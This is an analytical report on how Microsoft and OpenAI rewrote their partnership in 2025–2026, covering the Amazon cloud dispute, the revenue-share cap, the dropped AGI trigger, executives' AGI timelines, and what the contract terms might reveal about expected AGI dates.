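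By 18 March Microsoft was nevertheless considering legal action against both companies, according to Techzine, citing the Financial Times. TechSpot quotes a Microsoft insider who told the newspaper, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* describes Microsoft's view more cautiously, saying that the deal potentially violated the "spirit, if not the letter" of the contract. If that was Microsoft's view, it may have been less sure of winning than the insider's threat implied.

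The companies disagreed about the stateless API, which keeps no memory between requests. OpenAI had promised to run it only on Azure. Amazon and OpenAI were building a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, the AWS service for building applications with AI models, to give agents memory and context. But language models are themselves stateless, as UC Today's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* points out, and Frontier adds the memory in layers around them.

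If an insurer uses such an agent to handle claims, the agent's record of earlier letters and decisions can sit on Amazon's servers. But at every step the software sends an OpenAI model all the facts it needs, and the model answers and keeps nothing. OpenAI could have argued that it was selling a single stateful service, which the October terms allowed on any cloud. Microsoft could have replied that the service consisted of thousands of stateless calls, which had to run on Azure. If Microsoft was right, Amazon would have been selling agents that depended on a competitor's data centres at every step. That may be why Microsoft executives reportedly considered the arrangement unworkable (Network World, *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, 2026).

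Microsoft never sued. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella personally negotiated the changes over several weeks, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information. On 29 April, two days after the companies announced the changes, Amazon told investors that it had added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to Bedrock and expected GPT-5.5 within weeks, according to Malik (2026), *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*.

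### The terms of April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI again published a joint post instead of the contract. The post has five bullet points, and the table compares it with the October terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI or through 2030 | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure until AGI or through 2030, with an exception for US national security customers; most other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
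| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reported 20% of revenue, until AGI or through 2030 | Same percentage through 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reported 20% of Azure sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Until a verified declaration of AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies any declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

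On Microsoft's earnings call on 29 October 2025, Nadella told analysts that the revenue share, the exclusive IP rights and Azure's exclusivity over the API would continue "until AGI or through 2030", according to Microsoft's transcript. Presumably he meant whichever came first. The October post did not give the 2030 date. The amendment therefore did not extend the revenue share, but it removed the possibility that AGI would end it early. In exchange, Microsoft gave up at most four years and eight months of exclusivity.

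Azure's remaining privilege is weak and oddly worded. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception applies only if both conditions hold, so OpenAI might have to wait if Microsoft wanted to support a product but was not ready. Foley and the marketing news site PPC Land assume that either condition is enough, which makes more commercial sense. The companies did not explain how long Azure's head start lasts, and a single day would satisfy the wording.

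Nadella told analysts on 29 April that Microsoft had "a frontier model royalty-free" through 2032 and fully planned to exploit it. He had used nearly the same phrase in October 2025, when Microsoft was still paying OpenAI a revenue share. On the April call, Amy Hood linked the phrase to the end of those payments, so it was more accurate then than in October.

### The $38 billion cap and the $97 billion saving

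The companies did not publish the size of the cap. The Information reported on 11 May 2026 that the new deal would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (2026) put the cap at $38 billion, attributing the figure to The Information and one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to questions about it.

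The $97 billion saving appears to come from subtracting the $38 billion cap from the estimate by The Information that OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030. At a 20% rate, OpenAI would owe $135 billion on revenue of $675 billion, which it would earn only if it met its long-term goals. So $97 billion is close to the most the cap could save.

In the earlier illustration, OpenAI would have owed $108 billion through 2030 without the cap, which saves it $70 billion. If OpenAI's revenue instead stayed at its early 2026 level of about $23 billion a year, it would owe only about $23 billion over the five years. It would never reach the cap, which applies once its revenue totals $190 billion.

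Reuters describes the cap as covering "total revenue-sharing payments" but gives no starting date. If the cap counts everything since the partnership began, OpenAI had already used some of it. Payments for 2024 and 2025 totaled only roughly $3 billion, so about $35 billion would have remained at the start of 2026, and OpenAI would have saved at most about $100 billion on later payments. It is also unclear whether the cap includes payments that OpenAI deferred under the October terms.

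Microsoft seems to have conceded more in April 2026 than OpenAI had hoped for during the 2025 talks. OpenAI projected then that a lower percentage would save it more than $50 billion, according to The Information. If OpenAI earns $675 billion through 2030, a $38 billion cap is less than 6% of its revenue over that period, below the 8% it had projected for 2030 alone. The comparison is rough because the two estimates probably use different revenue forecasts.

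If OpenAI's value again rises by the amount it saves, Microsoft would recover about $24 billion of the $97 billion through its stake of about a quarter.

The cap also made the AGI trigger worth less to OpenAI. In the illustration, OpenAI reaches the $38 billion cap at the end of 2028. If the companies had introduced the cap and kept the trigger, a verified AGI declaration after that date would have saved OpenAI nothing. A declaration at the end of 2027 would have saved it $20 billion, compared with $90 billion without a cap. With the cap, OpenAI gave up much less by dropping the trigger, which is a good reason for the companies to have negotiated both changes together.

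### Research IP and the expert panel

The April post doesn't mention the expert panel or research IP, the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models. The companies described the deal as an amendment, so the terms they left out probably stayed in force. If so, Microsoft would still lose its research rights once the panel verified a declaration of AGI.

The companies may instead have given the research rights a fixed end date, or ended them, without announcing it. The Decoder and Foley both report that the AGI clause is gone, but this is certain only for the terms in the post. The phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" applies only to the revenue share. The post also does not mention the compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work, which would have ended once AGI was declared.

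Microsoft's comments since April do not settle the question. On the April earnings call, Nadella said that the company was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their cost (Microsoft, 2026). One example was Researcher, an assistant that Microsoft had changed to reason more or less depending on the complexity of the request. Microsoft could have done this with the weights and fine-tuning code of a released model, without any research rights.

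OpenAI may eventually have to publish the contract. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States generally has to include in its registration statement any contract its business substantially depends on, although it can black out some details. OpenAI has so far filed only a confidential draft of its statement, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, a guide for investors updated in November 2026. It must publish the statement at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

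The guide still gives 2032 as the end of Microsoft's model rights. Ámbito reported in late October that Microsoft's income from OpenAI still included revenue-share payments. Both are consistent with the April terms still being in force.

### How much the Amazon deal explains

The Information identified OpenAI's plan to sell on AWS as the immediate reason for the renegotiation, according to The Decoder. The order of events supports this. Microsoft threatened to sue in March, the companies allowed OpenAI to sell on any cloud in April, and Amazon was offering an OpenAI model two days later. Foley similarly thinks the amendment gave Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening, since OpenAI already had deals with Google and Amazon.

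Exclusivity had also become less useful to Microsoft because it was selling several competing models. Nadella told analysts on the April call that the two companies' customers "have different expectations in terms of their model diversity", according to CRN's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings*. Microsoft reported on the same call that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in a quarter.

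Two analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the advisory firm where Foley works, gave her further reasons. Wes Miller thought the amendment should help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working with Anthropic, "which arguably is the industry leader now". Foley notes that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025, which had worried some investors. But the companies announced no reduction in OpenAI's Azure purchases, so the amendment did little to reduce that exposure.

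The Amazon dispute and the market for several models explain why exclusivity ended. Once it had ended, the AGI condition on exclusivity had no purpose. But letting OpenAI sell on AWS did not require the companies to remove the AGI condition on the revenue share. The most likely reason they removed it is that Microsoft wanted something in return for giving up its exclusive rights. Hood told analysts, referring to the revenue share through 2030, that "the predictability of that is a real positive for us". Neither company has described the bargain in these terms, and it would also have to include the cap, which cost Microsoft far more than it saved by ending its own payments to OpenAI.

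### OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported in 2025 that OpenAI could list in the second half of 2026 at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to a March 2026 article in Mint. After the amendment, The Information reported that the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger long-term case to investors, and that some executives thought a listing could come by the end of the year.

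OpenAI filed its confidential draft to go public on 22 May, according to SmartAsset, four days after Musk's lawsuit failed because he had sued too late. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June because it expected the news to leak. Preparing a draft takes months, so OpenAI was almost certainly working on it during the April talks.

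To sell shares to the public with the clause in place, OpenAI would have had to explain the AGI trigger in its prospectus. Buyers would have had to guess when a verified declaration might come, with tens of billions of dollars depending on the date. Once the company was listed, its executives would also have known before anyone else whether they planned a declaration that could move both OpenAI's and Microsoft's share prices. They could have managed this by restricting their own trading, as executives do before a merger, but a fixed end date and a cap avoid the problem.

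The planned listing explains the cap better than it explains the end of the AGI trigger. The trigger was a complication for new shareholders, but they would also have benefited if AGI had ended the payments. The plan to list cannot explain the timing by itself, because OpenAI wanted the October 2025 recapitalisation partly to make raising money easier and still accepted the trigger in the same agreement.

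In September 2026 Altman ruled out listing OpenAI that year, as the company concentrated on safety concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to SmartAsset. When an interviewer asked in November whether the company would be ready to list in 2027, Greg Brockman, its president, answered "I think so" (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). The delay is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives in April, when its executives were reportedly still discussing a 2026 listing.

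### The cost of a trigger nobody had defined in public

The companies' explanation is close to this one, although they did not mention AGI. They wrote that they wanted to simplify the partnership and used the words "certainty" and "greater predictability". PPC Land notes that they did not say explicitly why they ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. "Certainty" could refer to the AGI condition, the cap or the end of the dispute with Amazon.

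The dispute itself is better evidence. Microsoft threatened to sue less than five months after the two companies signed the October agreement, and less than three weeks after they publicly agreed about the Amazon partnership. They disagreed about which products counted as a stateless API, although "stateless" is an ordinary term in software engineering. Whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work would have been much harder to settle, and far more money would have depended on the answer. So both sides had good reason to remove the vaguest condition while they were rewriting the contract anyway.

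However, OpenAI may have accepted a new AGI condition two months before it dropped the old one. According to SmartAsset, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI either achieving AGI or listing its shares by the end of 2028. The AGI part is less certain, because *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* describes the conditions other than a listing as undisclosed. The Amazon condition would be easier for OpenAI to accept than the old one, because it could collect the money by listing its shares, without having to prove that it has built AGI.

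### Expectations about AGI

The companies might also have dropped the clause because their expectations about when AGI would arrive had changed. If OpenAI had come to think AGI was further away, it would have valued the trigger less and given it up for a smaller concession. If Microsoft had come to think AGI was closer, it would have offered more to protect its revenue share and been readier to give up exclusivity that it expected AGI to end soon.

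There is no direct evidence for either change. Neither company gave either one as a reason, and neither Miller nor Berry mentioned them to Foley. The Information's account, as relayed by The Decoder and Reuters, is about Amazon and the listing. The timing is not much evidence either. The companies confirmed the AGI terms on 27 February, so any change of mind must have come in the following two months, or begun earlier without yet affecting what they told the public.

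The companies could also have made the same deal without changing their estimates of how likely a verified AGI declaration was. Suppose that in both October and April, each thought there was a one in five chance of one by the end of 2028. In October they had little reason to remove the trigger, because neither was planning to reopen the contract. By April they were already renegotiating it. OpenAI wanted to sell on Amazon's cloud and cap its payments, and Microsoft could ask for a guaranteed revenue share in exchange.

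## What did each company say and do about AGI dates at the time?

Sam Altman and Satya Nadella talked publicly about AGI before and after they signed the October 2025 agreement. They gave few dates, and most were for something narrower than AGI, such as an automated researcher.

### OpenAI's targets for automated research

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He was writing about how to build AGI and gave no year, but Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, took this and similar remarks as hints that AGI could arrive that year or within the next few years. "Traditionally understood" presumably refers to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is close to the wording of the 2019 contract.

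He was less interested in the term on 28 October 2025, the day the companies announced the agreement. In a livestream that day, he called AGI "hugely overloaded" and said the world was already in the middle of a process that would take several years. He thought aiming for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 was more useful than looking for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the plan in two steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the first as a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, which would speed up human scientists' work. The second was a system that could run research projects on its own by March 2028.

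Altman hedged both dates. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling the first "plausible". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports his warning on X that OpenAI might fail completely. Both dates were targets, which a company may set to help organise its work even when it has less than an even chance of meeting them.

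OpenAI kept to the plan. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. By then OpenAI had specified that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This matches the description from March, so OpenAI does not seem to have loosened the test since then. However, it chose the test and judged the result itself.

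Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says OpenAI's figures measure how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An intern of this kind is still far from a system that runs its own projects. Meeting the first date is therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the second, a target it repeated in September 2026.

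Altman also used the word AGI loosely. In late 2025 he said on a podcast that "we built AGI", within about two months of the livestream in which he had described AGI as a process still under way. By September 2026 OpenAI was writing about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Willison (2026) called recursive self-improvement "their new AGI" in *Research acceleration*.

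### Nadella's doubts about AGI

In February 2025, Nadella made his best-known comments on the subject in the interview *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*. He dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test. The interviewer, Patel, also asked whether a system would ever automate everything a person can do on a computer.

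Nadella replied that the tasks in this kind of work are not fixed. If an AI agent sorts his email, he has a new job, such as reviewing the three drafts it thinks he should read. If the agent learns to do that too, "there will be a third thing". He also expected the law to limit deployment before technology did, because a person has to be liable for what a system does.

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's argument was about the definition of AGI. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that he does not expect AGI any time soon, which is a reasonable reading of his tone. But someone who expected AI to do most of today's office work by 2030 could have given the same answers, because people would be doing other work. The argument also applies to the contract's phrase "most economically valuable work", if the panel had to count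 jobs that appeared only after machines took over the old ones.

Nadella was more direct on Microsoft's earnings call on 29 October 2025, the day after the companies announced the agreement. He told analysts that he did not think AGI, as the contract defined it, would be achieved any time soon. This is the most relevant statement from either side, because he knew the contract and was referring to its definition. But "any time soon" could mean only the next two or three years, or the whole period to 2032.

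A few days later Nadella spoke again with Patel, along with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. In Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella described AI as possibly the biggest change since the Industrial Revolution but still in its "early innings". He hoped that economic change that once took 70 or even 150 years might take 20 or 25. He also mentioned "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" still needed from research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

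Dwarkesh Patel then asked Nadella what a cloud company should do if it thinks what Altman expects in three years will arrive around 2040. Nadella neither accepted nor corrected the date, so 2040 is Patel's guess at Nadella's view. Nadella said Microsoft should budget for research computing as it does for other research and let customer demand decide the rest.

### Suleyman's superintelligence team

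Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI business. On 6 November 2025 he announced the new MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and wanted people to stop "endlessly debating capabilities or timing".

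He did give dates for narrower achievements. He expected "medical superintelligence", meaning expert-level diagnosis and clinical planning, within a few years. His evidence was a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the difficult diagnostic cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for the best doctors. He also thought AI assistants working on their own could become reliably useful within six to 18 months, according to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*, a summary of a Bloomberg interview.

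In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Suleyman estimates that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce models that match the best available. He was estimating how long Microsoft would take to catch up with its competitors, not when AGI would arrive.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

| Who | When | Definition or test | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
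| Altman | January 2025 | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | None |
| Nadella | February 2025 | World economy growing by 10% a year | None |
| Altman and Pachocki | 28 October 2025 | An AI system that does AI research on its own | March 2028, as a target |
| Nadella | 29 October 2025 | AGI as the contract defined it | Not any time soon |
| Suleyman | 6 November 2025 | AI that matches humans at all tasks | None |
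| Altman | Late 2025 | Not stated | Already built |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |

Altman's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher and Nadella's "not any time soon" for AGI could both have been right. AI research is one occupation, and the 2019 contract's definition of AGI covered most economically valuable work. A panel could have accepted that OpenAI had built an excellent automated researcher in 2028 and still rejected a declaration of AGI.

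The gap between the researcher and AGI depends on how much the researcher would speed up everything else. If it helped OpenAI automate most other work within a year, the target would imply AGI in about 2029. If that took six years because of slow robots, regulation or a shortage of computing, the target would imply AGI in about 2034, after Microsoft's licence had ended. OpenAI did not estimate this gap in the statements above.

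Nadella's growth test would probably be met later than the contract's definition, because companies would have to reorganise around AI before the economy grew faster. Suleyman's definition is also stricter than the contract's, since "all tasks" covers more than most of the valuable ones. A Microsoft executive could therefore sincerely describe AGI as distant while expecting that a system might satisfy the panel much sooner.

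### Microsoft's own models and those of its rivals

Microsoft's actions are harder to misrepresent than its executives' statements because actions cost money. Before October 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and limited the computing it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" in an interview for *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He also said that Microsoft had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year while trying to extend its access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft was therefore preparing to rely less on OpenAI before it had secured the licence through 2032.

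Microsoft's own models were modest at first. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft had trained its text model on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The model entered LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, at about 13th place, and Patel put it at 36th by the time of the interview. Nadella said Microsoft's image model ranked ninth among image models. He wanted Microsoft to build models that were cheaper or faster for particular products, work towards one that combined text, images and audio, and do longer-term research, rather than spend computing on copying GPT models it could already use.

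Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to self-sufficiency. By June 2026, around the time of Microsoft's Build developer conference, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) was already describing some of Microsoft's models as frontier models. That was seven months after Suleyman's estimate of a year or two, although "frontier" has no agreed threshold. Microsoft's *Watch Satya Nadella on a No Priors x Latent Space crossover special* mentions a more practical plan for customers, which was to give every business its own "hill climbing machine", presumably a system that keeps improving at that business's tasks.

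Microsoft also bought from OpenAI's competitors. It began using Anthropic's models in September 2025, the month before the agreement, according to Field. Nadella told Patel that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already used them. GitHub was also planning a single subscription for coding agents from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

All of this is consistent with either an early or a late AGI date. Microsoft would have needed its own researchers if it expected a verified declaration in 2029, because its rights to OpenAI's research would end then. Even if it expected no AGI before 2040, it would have needed models to replace OpenAI's after 2032. Buying from Anthropic made sense in either case, since customers wanted a choice and Microsoft wanted to depend less on one supplier.

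Microsoft's data-centre plans are somewhat better evidence. Dylan Patel told Nadella that SemiAnalysis had once expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. After Microsoft gave up several sites in the second half of 2024, the estimate fell to about 9.5 gigawatts. Nadella said he did not want to build for a single customer or be stuck with one generation of chips for four or five years. He also needed capacity in Europe, India and other places where customers or regulators required it.

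These are sensible priorities if demand for AI grows steadily. A company that expected AGI around 2028 would have had a strong reason to keep the sites, since computing would probably be scarce and very valuable. But Nadella's plans also reflected his view of competition. He agreed that if one model were used everywhere and learned from every job it did, other companies could no longer compete. He did not expect this, because customers already used different models for different purposes, as they do with databases. So he could have held back even if he thought AGI was fairly close, provided he expected several companies to have it.

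### Reasons to shade the dates

OpenAI had reason to make AGI sound close. Until October 2025 its board could decide alone that AGI had arrived, and a threat to do so was more credible if AGI seemed near. Altman's January 2025 remark came shortly after OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace its capped-profit structure, a change that required Microsoft's consent. There is no evidence that he wrote it to pressure Microsoft, but it would have helped to do so.

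The other reason was money. According to Field, OpenAI could have lost up to $10 billion in funding if it had not completed the change by the end of 2025. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, points out that OpenAI presented its research targets the same day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. When Dwarkesh Patel asked about AI labs' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028, Nadella replied that independent labs "have to put some numbers out there" to raise money. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had performed well so far. His comment was about revenue, but the same incentive applies to research targets.

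OpenAI also had reasons for caution, since claiming that AGI was imminent could attract regulators and frighten the public. Calling the term overloaded allowed Altman to promise investors rapid progress without saying that a declaration was coming. The March 2028 target deserves more weight than his general remarks because outsiders can check whether OpenAI met it, and missing it would embarrass the company.

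Microsoft had the opposite incentive. On 29 October 2025, its shareholders had just learned that AGI could end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. By telling them that AGI was not close, Nadella implied that both would probably last until 2030. US securities law penalises misleading statements to investors but gives companies considerable protection for forecasts, so a vague phrase like "any time soon" carried little legal risk.

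Nadella's view had been similar in February, which makes it less likely that he invented it for shareholders. But Microsoft already had a reason to play down AGI claims then, because OpenAI's board could still end Microsoft's rights. He also could not sound too sceptical about AI, since Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres and selling AI products. His usual position, that AI would transform the economy but AGI was a poor way to measure it, suited both needs.

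Suleyman had to recruit researchers who wanted to work on ambitious projects, but he also had to explain why Microsoft's models were behind. He presented the team as more cautious than its competitors. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He would have gained little by predicting AGI within a few years.

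Altman had reasons to give an early date for AGI and Nadella had reasons to give a late one, so they probably disagreed less in private than in public. OpenAI's September 2026 update is a partial test of this. The companies had already removed the AGI trigger from the revenue share, so OpenAI no longer needed an early date to bargain with Microsoft over it, but it kept March 2028 anyway. However, it did need investors, and part of Amazon's investment reportedly depended on OpenAI reaching AGI or listing its shares by the end of 2028.

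## Can expected AGI dates be inferred from the terms?

Altman and Nadella both had reasons to slant what they said about AGI, so the money they agreed to exchange might be a better guide to what they expected. Similarly, a homeowner who pays $600 a year to insure a $300,000 house against fire presumably thinks a fire is possible, and the premium gives a rough idea of how likely she thinks it is. An expectation inferred from what someone agreed to, rather than from what they said, is a revealed belief. The AGI trigger looks well suited to this kind of inference because it tied large sums to a single event.

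### The value of removing the trigger

Suppose Microsoft has a right worth $10 billion a year from 2026 through 2032 and loses it once the expert panel verifies AGI. Removing this trigger lets Microsoft keep the right for all seven years. With the trigger in place, Microsoft would lose a given year's $10 billion only if the panel had verified AGI by then, so removing it is worth $10 billion times the probability of that happening. The total value is the sum over the seven years.

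Let h be the chance that the panel verifies AGI in a given year, if it has not already done so. The probability that it has verified AGI by year t is then 1 − (1 − h)^t. If h is 15%, this probability is 15% in 2026, about 28% in 2027 and 68% in 2032. The probabilities for the seven years add up to 3.15, so removing the trigger is worth $31.5 billion.

| Yearly chance of verification | Chance by the end of 2032 | Year by which verification is more likely than not | Value of removing the trigger |
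|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 2039 | $12.7 billion |
| 15% | 68% | 2030 | $31.5 billion |
| 30% | 92% | 2027 | $48.6 billion |

These values are undiscounted. If Microsoft could earn 10% a year on its money, the $31.5 billion would be worth $20.3 billion at the start of 2026. The table also assumes that Microsoft loses the whole $10 billion in the year of verification. If the loss began the following year, the removal would be worth $24.7 billion.

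An outsider who knew the price could use it to estimate the chance of verification. If Microsoft had paid $25 billion to remove the trigger, and the right were worth $10 billion a year, the implied chance would be about 11% a year, and verification would be more likely than not by 2031. But the estimate depends on what the right is worth. If it is worth $15 billion a year, the same price implies about 7% a year and 2035. If it is worth $5 billion, the price implies about 32% a year and 2027.

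So a threefold uncertainty about the value of the right moves the inferred date by eight years. The real uncertainty was probably larger, because nobody outside the companies knows what Microsoft's research rights were worth, and the revenue share depended on how fast OpenAI grew.

### What a signed deal reveals

Even an exact price would not have revealed either company's estimate. Microsoft would pay no more for the removal than it expected to lose otherwise, and OpenAI would accept no less than it expected to gain from the trigger. If Microsoft thinks the yearly chance of the trigger is 15% and OpenAI thinks it is 5%, any price between $12.7 billion and $31.5 billion suits both. A price of $25 billion would show only that Microsoft's estimate was at least 11% and OpenAI's at most 11%.

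Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, sets out the same inequality for an ordinary bet. Two people consider a ticket that pays $1 if a Republican wins a presidential election. The buyer accepts any price up to her probability of a Republican win, and the seller accepts any price down to his, so they can trade only at a price between the two probabilities.

In public, OpenAI's leaders sounded more confident about AGI than Microsoft's. Suppose those statements were sincere, and OpenAI put the chance of AGI at 30% a year while Microsoft put it at 5%. By the inequality, OpenAI would want at least $48.6 billion to give up the trigger and Microsoft would pay at most $12.7 billion, so they should have kept the trigger. Instead, they removed it from the licence in October 2025 and from the revenue share in April 2026.

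One possible explanation is that the right was worth more to Microsoft than it cost OpenAI. Microsoft could use the models in its office software and GitHub, while OpenAI would lose only the extra sales it could have made without Microsoft's licence. Suppose the licence brings Microsoft $10 billion a year and costs OpenAI $2 billion. OpenAI would then accept $9.7 billion for the right even if it put the chance of AGI at 30% a year, and Microsoft would pay up to $12.7 billion even if it put the chance at 5%. This can't explain the revenue share, where each dollar Microsoft receives is a dollar OpenAI pays. There, the companies either held different views from the ones they expressed or settled the difference through other terms.

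In October, Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated the licence, the panel, the 27% stake, the Azure purchase and OpenAI's restructuring together, so they could trade concessions on one term for gains on another. They published the value of the stake and of the Azure purchase, but no price for letting the licence continue after AGI. Each company needed only the package as a whole to be acceptable. Microsoft might have valued access to post-AGI models at $5 billion, conceded something worth $15 billion for it, and still gained overall because of its stake. The deal also lifted two restrictions on Microsoft that Goldman and Kahn described, one on doing its own AGI research and one on the size of the models it could train. Outsiders cannot tell which concession was exchanged for which gain.

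### Why parties who disagree can both gain from a trigger

A disagreement about dates makes an AGI trigger easy to write but hard to remove. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will be verified by the end of 2028, and Microsoft thinks there is a 10% chance. Microsoft offers to waive $10 billion of revenue share if that happens, in return for $2.5 billion now. OpenAI values the promise at $4 billion, so it expects to gain $1.5 billion. Microsoft expects the promise to cost it $1 billion, so it also expects to gain $1.5 billion. Negotiators often use such contingent contracts to get past a disagreement about the future because neither side has to persuade the other.

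This may be why the AGI condition stayed on the revenue share in October 2025. If Nadella believed what he told analysts, that AGI was not coming any time soon, Microsoft gave up little by keeping a condition that was valuable to OpenAI. But the condition was carried over from earlier contracts, so the companies may have kept it without reconsidering it.

*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) points out that a party's willingness to accept a bet, such as a contingent contract, also gives the other side information. OpenAI's staff see models that the public does not. If OpenAI is eager for a term that pays out when AGI arrives by 2028, Microsoft should wonder what OpenAI has seen and raise its own estimate of the chance of AGI by then. The paper shows that if two parties start with the same beliefs and each knows what kind of evidence the other could have, just discussing a bet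 reveals enough to make one of them refuse it.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a broader result of this kind. In their model, traders who dislike risk have already made every mutually beneficial exchange, and then receive private information. However good that information is, they can never agree on a further trade, because each knows that the others would accept only a deal that benefits themselves.

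These results allow for a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, as long as private information about AGI was not its only source of gain. The two companies clearly had other gains to make from trade, since OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and Microsoft wanted longer access to the models. They may also have started with different beliefs about AGI. Experts who read the same published research disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and neither theorem applies to disagreement that does not come from private evidence.

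The no-trade result also depends on having enough contracts to hedge every relevant risk, as *Information, trade and incomplete markets* (2005) shows. Without them, new information generally leads to trade. Nobody sells a policy that pays out if an expert panel verifies AGI, so Microsoft could protect itself only by renegotiating with OpenAI. A promising result in OpenAI's laboratory could therefore have led to new terms even if both companies interpreted it the same way. The April 2026 renegotiation fits this account, but the dispute over Amazon could explain it at least as well.

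Private information also increases how much two parties must disagree before they will bet. In an example from Morris, each person has a private clue about the outcome and knows that the other has one too. They bet only if the buyer's initial odds are more than four times the seller's. If Microsoft puts the chance of verification at 20%, which is odds of one to four, OpenAI has to put it above 50%. Without private clues, 21% would be enough. The factor of four depends on the kind of clue in the example, but in general two parties can disagree a good deal and still not bet.

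Microsoft's research rights should have narrowed this gap, because they covered models that OpenAI used only internally. But Microsoft could not learn from them when OpenAI intended to declare AGI. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies negotiations in which each side's private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the contract applies. That assumption is realistic for a wind speed or a drug approval, but the panel could have checked OpenAI's test results and still disagreed with OpenAI about whether they amounted to AGI.

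### Insurance between parties who agree

Suppose both companies think there is a 10% chance that verification will cost Microsoft $50 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, but a cautious Microsoft might pay $8 billion to avoid the risk, as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. An outsider who divides $8 billion by $50 billion would conclude that Microsoft put the chance at 16%.

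Microsoft might not be so cautious, because its shareholders own many other companies and can absorb a loss at one of them. But if Microsoft had lost the models behind its products, it would have had to rebuild them in a hurry while its customers looked for alternatives. That would have hurt much more than a missing payment, so Microsoft had more reason to insure against losing the licence than against losing the revenue share.

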